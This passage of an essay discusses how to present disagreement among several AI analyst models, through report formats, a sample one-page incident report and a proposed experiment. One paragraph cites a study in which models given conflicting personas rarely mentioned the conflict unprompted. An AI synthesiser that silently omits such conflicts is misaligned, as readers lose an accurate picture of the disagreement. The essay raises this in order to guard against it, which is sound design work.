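National Intelligence Estimates use the fourth format, a majority view with a dissent. This panel has no majority, so the synthesiser has to choose which pair's view to put first. It could just as accurately have written that the supplier was probably not the way in and that two analysts disagree. A reader who doesn't know the order was arbitrary may not take the second position seriously.

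Giving the dissenters' reasons probably helps. In the hotel review experiment by Reingold and colleagues, people who saw a second model's opposing explanation accepted fewer wrong predictions and reported the least trust in the AI. But everyone who saw the second model's prediction also saw its explanation, so we can't tell whether just saying that another model disagreed would have worked as well.

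Only the last format tells the company what to find out. It plays down smaller differences within each pair, and it depends on the synthesiser picking the right crux. The company may also expect the check to settle the question, when the build records would only move the estimate to about 15 or 85 percent. Some disagreements have no crux. The gap between Morell and the head of the bin Laden team came largely from experience and temperament, and a synthesiser told to name a crux might have invented one. Its instructions should let it report that it found none.

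### Can readers find the crux?

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, built a system that looks for the point where analysts begin to disagree. Four small models each answer a question three times, and a larger model breaks the 12 answers into steps. The system merges steps that mean the same thing and counts how many answers contain each one. It then shows the best-supported line of reasoning for each competing answer.

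One question asked whether Alice was related to Bob under a law covering "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer". Eight of the 12 answers were "false", based on the mistaken assumption that Alice was the taxpayer. The other four were "true", based on the correct reasoning that Alice was the daughter of Bob's brother. A vote count would have favored the wrong answer, but a reader who saw both lines of reasoning could have checked the case to see who the taxpayer was.

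Eighteen student volunteers tried this format and two others. For each question, they had to find the central step in the majority's reasoning and the step where the answers diverged. The majority was wrong in half the cases.

| What the students read | Found the steps | Median time per question | Median effort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing lines of reasoning, as a graph | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |
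| Vote count with all 12 answers | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Transcript of a debate between models | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred the graph for future use. It saved time but did not make people better at finding the disagreement. Some of the time saved must have come from having less to read, since people given the vote count also had 12 full answers to read. The test did not measure whether people chose the right side after finding the disagreement.

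This kind of report relies on a model to extract the steps accurately. When the volunteers compared a sample of extracted steps with the original text, they judged 64 percent fully supported, 32 percent partly supported and 3 percent unsupported. A report that names a crux should therefore let the reader open the answers the crux came from. Parulekar and colleagues also warn that a step shared by many models may still be wrong.

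### A one-page report

The following report uses the crux format and adds the information a reader needs to judge it. Its details are invented, except for the four estimates and the costs of the two options.

> **Did the intruder get in through the supplier's software?**
>
> The analysts are evenly split, and their pooled estimate is 50 percent. Disconnecting is cheaper above 25 percent, so disconnect if you have to decide today. If you can wait until tomorrow, one check would probably show which pair is right.
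>
> **82 and 88 percent (analysts A and B).** The update log lists the intruder's file. A and B conclude that the supplier's update installed it.
>
> **12 and 18 percent (analysts C and D).** C and D read the same log but think the intruder added the file later and gave it a false date. They point to a staff account that someone used from abroad that night.
>
> **What would settle it.** The supplier's build records list every file in the update, and the supplier can send them tomorrow. Getting and reading them would cost about 0.1 units, including the risk of staying connected for another day. They would probably move the estimate to about 15 or 85 percent. The expected cost is 0.9 units if you wait for them and 1.0 if you disconnect now.
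>
> **Evidence.** All four analysts had the update log and the account records. None had the build records.
>
> **Independence.** The analysts are four models from three companies, and they answered separately. On 200 earlier questions they often made the same mistakes, so count them as about two independent opinions.
>
> **Who wrote this.** A fifth model wrote the text, and ordinary code copied in the four estimates. The duty security manager compared it with the original answers and chose to weight them equally.
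>
> *Open the four unedited answers.*

Much of this follows ICD 203. ODNI wants a clear main message up front and requires analysts to separate their evidence from their assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state the assumption, explain what follows if it is wrong, and identify what would change the judgement. This is close to asking for a crux, except that each analyst examines her own argument and nobody has to compare it with a rival's. The directive separately requires that customers be told about significant differences between agencies.

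A standard shows what experienced agencies want from a report, but not whether following it helps readers make better decisions. The table separates the parts of a report that are based on a standard or a finding from those based mostly on judgement.

| Part of the report | Why include it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Main message first | ODNI requires it | Standard |
| Every estimate as a percentage | Words can hide large gaps or exaggerate small ones | Finding |
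| What each position rests on | ODNI requires it, and a dissent with reasons reduced overreliance | Standard and finding |
| The crux | Readers located the disagreement faster | Finding, from 18 people |
| The check | ODNI asks what would change the judgement | Standard |
| Cost of the check | The company can't otherwise tell whether to wait | Arithmetic; showing it is a judgement |
| Evidence apart from likelihood | ODNI keeps confidence and likelihood in separate sentences | Standard |
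| Independence | Models share many errors | Finding; how to word it is a judgement |
| Who wrote the summary | Someone must answer for what it left out | Judgement |
| Link to the unedited answers | The reader can check the summary | Judgement |
| Length of one page | Readers are busy | Judgement |

The independence line gives "about two" instead of the error correlation behind it, 0.4, because few readers could use the correlation. At that correlation, four analysts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. A company that hasn't tested its panel should write that it doesn't know how often the models share errors, and should at least name the models.

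A report should name the summary's author because a synthesiser may recognise a conflict and still not mention it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models that had been told to adopt two incompatible personas. When the researchers asked directly whether both could be satisfied, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72 percent of responses. During ordinary tasks, they acknowledged it unprompted in only 22 percent of responses, mentioned some tension in another 36 percent, and mentioned nothing in 42 percent. This is only an analogy, because the study tested conflicting instructions rather than conflicting evidence. But a designer can guard against the problem with little effort by asking the synthesiser, in a separate query, whether all the analysts could be right, and comparing the reply with its draft.

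The two positions appear side by side near the top because that suits how people read several answers. In interviews for *LLMartini* (2025), users of multiple models typically looked over the general structure first, then compared similarities and differences.

### MEDLEY shows the consensus first

A single page can show the views of four analysts but may not have room for 30. In *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026) propose a layout for large medical panels. They sent 12 invented cases to more than 30 language models and labeled each diagnosis by the share of models that suggested it: "primary" for at least 30 percent, "alternative" for 10 to 29 percent and "minority" for less than 10 percent.

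In the proposed display, the doctor would first see only the consensus diagnosis and an overall indicator of uncertainty. She could expand the screen to see the alternative and minority diagnoses, and the system would show the full range when disagreement is likely to be useful. It would also group different names for the same disease. These features are meant to limit mental load, which is a serious problem when there are so many diagnoses. One case of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, produced 58 alternatives.

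The demonstration involved no patients and didn't measure accuracy, and Abtahi and colleagues leave the best thresholds to later research. Still, their results are a reason to worry about showing only the consensus. In six of the 12 cases, the leading diagnosis in the published table differs from the disease in the case's title. For example, the case titled "Wilson's Disease", a disorder in which copper builds up in the body, has post-traumatic stress disorder as its leading diagnosis, with 90 percent consensus. Consensus averaged about 86 percent in these six cases and 63 percent in the other six. It is unclear whether the models missed the diseases or the table has errors. If the models missed them, the opening screen would have shown higher consensus, on average, in the cases where the consensus was wrong.

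MEDLEY would also tell the doctor about the model behind each minority diagnosis, such as where its training data came from. In Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi describes a model trained on Eastern Mediterranean data that flagged a genetic condition all the others had missed. The MEDLEY paper has a similar example, but it is hypothetical and involves four models. In the demonstration, familial Mediterranean fever was the leading diagnosis in its case, and European models mentioned it less often than American ones (2.0 times per model, compared with 5.6). A model's country of origin therefore seems a poor reason to trust its dissent. The researchers also had no detailed records of the models' training data, so a doctor would have to guess at each model's strengths.

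### Advice for British intelligence agencies

The British government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of how to present AI-assisted intelligence to senior officials. For that study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using invented output from an AI classifier.

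The officials scrutinised the AI's output much more than they would other intelligence. They trusted it more to detect events than to explain causes, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. Their technical knowledge varied so much that the experts led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

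Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- The body that sets British assessment standards should write guidance on how to describe AI-related uncertainty and when to tell readers that analysts used AI.
- Reports should stay understandable to non-specialists, with technical details available on request.
- The training academy for intelligence analysts should find out what training they need.
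- Decision makers and their staff should get basic briefings on AI and on how agencies test it.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI.
- The government should accredit AI systems for intelligence work, while each organisation tests whether a system suits a particular problem.

The advice comes from a small group, and the researchers acknowledge that officials may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed. It also concerns uncertainty about a single AI system more than conflict between several. This second limitation matters most for another of the researchers' proposals, which is to reduce an AI model's technical measures to two scores, for accuracy and consistency, and then combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating. The human analyst would use this rating when choosing a probability word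 and writing a confidence statement. This may suit a classifier with a long record, but on a divided panel it would have the same fault as a single "low confidence" label.

Participants generally thought final reports would rarely need more detail than the fact that AI had been used, because a human analyst remains responsible for weighing its limitations. A company with an AI panel may have no such analyst, so the model report includes the name of the person who checked the summary.

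Hughes and colleagues put a classifier's error rate at various settings in a second layer, and most officials can do without it if someone competent has assessed it. But MEDLEY's second layer contains minority diagnoses, and a doctor may well change the treatment if she learns that a quarter of the panel suspects another disease.

### When does a minority view earn space?

The effect of MEDLEY's cut-offs depends on the size of the panel. On a panel of four, each analyst is 25 percent of the total, so no view could fall into the minority category. With 30 models, a view held by two would always be in that category, even if only those two had read the update.

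A single dissent is also weak evidence on a large panel. In Fujie's model of independent advisers, if each adviser is 90 percent accurate, at least one dissents on 34 percent of questions in a panel of four and on 96 percent in a panel of 30. A report that gave every dissent a paragraph would need one for almost every question the larger panel answered.

A better test is whether the view could change the decision. Suppose nine analysts put the likelihood of compromise at 10 percent and a tenth puts it at 90. The mean is 18 percent, so the company would stay connected. But if the tenth analyst deserves more than about 19 percent of the weight, the estimate rises above 25 percent and the company should disconnect, so the reader needs to see the tenth analyst's argument. If the nine had answered 60 percent instead, no weight on the tenth would change the choice, and one line with a link would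 be enough. ODNI takes a similar view in its standard on alternatives, which it considers especially important when an unlikely event could have serious consequences.

The report should also include a dissent if it cites a fact the majority didn't address, such as a file that is older than the update that supposedly delivered it. The synthesiser should first confirm that the fact is in the record, because including dissents without this check would reward analysts for inventing facts.

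These tests determine which views the report includes, but the included views need not get equal treatment. In the earlier variation, one of the four analysts had never received the supplier's update. After sending it, the synthesiser might write: "Three analysts matched the file to the update and answer 85 to 90 percent. The fourth answered 15 percent before reading the update and 80 percent afterwards." These two sentences keep the original estimate on record without the false balance that two paragraphs of equal length would create.

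Somebody still has to judge which view is weaker, and a synthesiser may share the majority's errors. It is safer for the synthesiser to report what each analyst read and which objections each one answered than to call one position "less convincing". No experiment has established which dissents a report should include, and a company could reasonably set a lower threshold for including dissents about safety than about cost.

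### Does a click recreate false consensus?

Putting the dissenting analysts' reasoning behind a link hides the disagreement if the first screen gives no sign of it. An uncertainty indicator isn't enough, because a yellow bar looks the same whether the analysts lack evidence or half of them reject the conclusion. The report can leave the full reasoning behind a link if the first screen includes a summary such as "seven analysts think the supplier is sound, and two think the log shows otherwise." The reader then knows what the link contains and can decide whether to open it.

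An optional layer also saves time. In the film review experiments by Lu and colleagues, second opinions lengthened decisions when they appeared automatically, but not when people had to request them. Some people who requested one used it well, but we can learn little from them about readers who never click.

Mishra and colleagues instead suggest revealing the separate assessments only when they conflict. This would remove the false reassurance that their car buyers took from agreement, but perhaps only briefly, because a regular user would soon learn the rule and take the absence of separate assessments as a sign of agreement. The researchers haven't tested the rule.

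Their other suggestions are easier to accept. Participants saw that the assessments conflicted but got no indication of what that meant for the advice, so a report could add how often the panel had been right in similar splits. It could also explain why the analysts disagree. In the experiment, one explanation covered the car's visible condition and another covered its specifications, but neither addressed why they led to different conclusions. Listing A's reasons and then C's would have the same problem. The model report avoids this by giving both readings of the same log entry.

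### When time is short

A hurried reader may see only the first few lines, so they have to contain the recommendation and the disagreement. If the company has an hour to decide, the whole report could be:

> We recommend disconnecting the supplier now. The four estimates are 12, 18, 82 and 88 percent, and disconnecting is cheaper if the estimate is above 25 percent. The analysts disagree about when the intruder's file arrived. Tomorrow's build records may show that you can reconnect.

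The note leaves out the reasoning, the independence line and the cost of the check. The company doesn't need the cost, because it can't wait for the check anyway. The note keeps the four estimates, which take only a few words and prevent the company from announcing that its analysts all blamed the supplier.

Some decisions leave no time even for that. For those, the company can decide in advance what to do if the analyses split evenly. Given these costs, the right choice is to disconnect, and the company could write that into its emergency plan. Experts could also brief decision makers beforehand, as Hughes and colleagues recommend, but a briefing just before a meeting helps only if the meeting is scheduled in advance.

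### An experiment to compare the formats

Existing studies tested different formats on different questions, so their results cannot be used to rank the five formats. Researchers could compare the formats directly by recruiting people who handle security incidents and giving each of them 16 cases like the supplier's, with stated costs and a known answer. They would assign each person at random to one of the five formats, or to a sixth group that sees a single analyst's answer. The panel's answers to each case would be the same in all five formats. Some cases would need pooled estimates above the cost threshold and others below it, so that participants could not succeed by always choosing to disconnect.

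Participants would decide once before seeing the panel and again afterwards, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time, as participants did in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). In some cases they could also buy a check before deciding. The main outcomes would be:

- the total cost of each person's decisions, including any checks;
- how often people followed the panel when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong, scored separately;
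- whether they bought checks that could change the decision and declined those that could not;
- whether they could explain afterwards what the analysts had disagreed about;
- how long they took.

Seeing which checks people buy is a useful way to test a format, because a pooled number might lead them to buy too few, and a vivid account of a disagreement might lead them to buy checks that couldn't affect their choice.

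To control for the quality of the advice, the researchers could copy the car experiment, in which the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. That shows how people react to disagreement itself, but it also makes ignoring disagreement a sensible strategy. As Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, their design can't show whether people would have used disagreement as a warning if it had predicted errors. In a second set of cases, disagreement should therefore predict errors. For example, the panel could be right 85 percent of the time when the analysts agree and 65 percent when they split. Participants would need feedback on some practice cases to learn that splits signal less reliable advice. A good format should make people more cautious about splits in the second set than in the first.

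The car experiment would need large groups to detect small differences in accuracy. With 60 people per group and 16 cases per person, it could reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points between two groups. Detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly four times as many people, or 1,440 across the six groups, and more if the researchers also put half of each group under time pressure.

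The arithmetic in the supplier example suggests a prediction to register in advance. When people have to act at once, the pooled number should do as well as any longer format, because it already contains what the choice depends on. The crux format should do better only when people can buy a check before acting. If it does no better even then, a company would have little reason to pay for the longer report.
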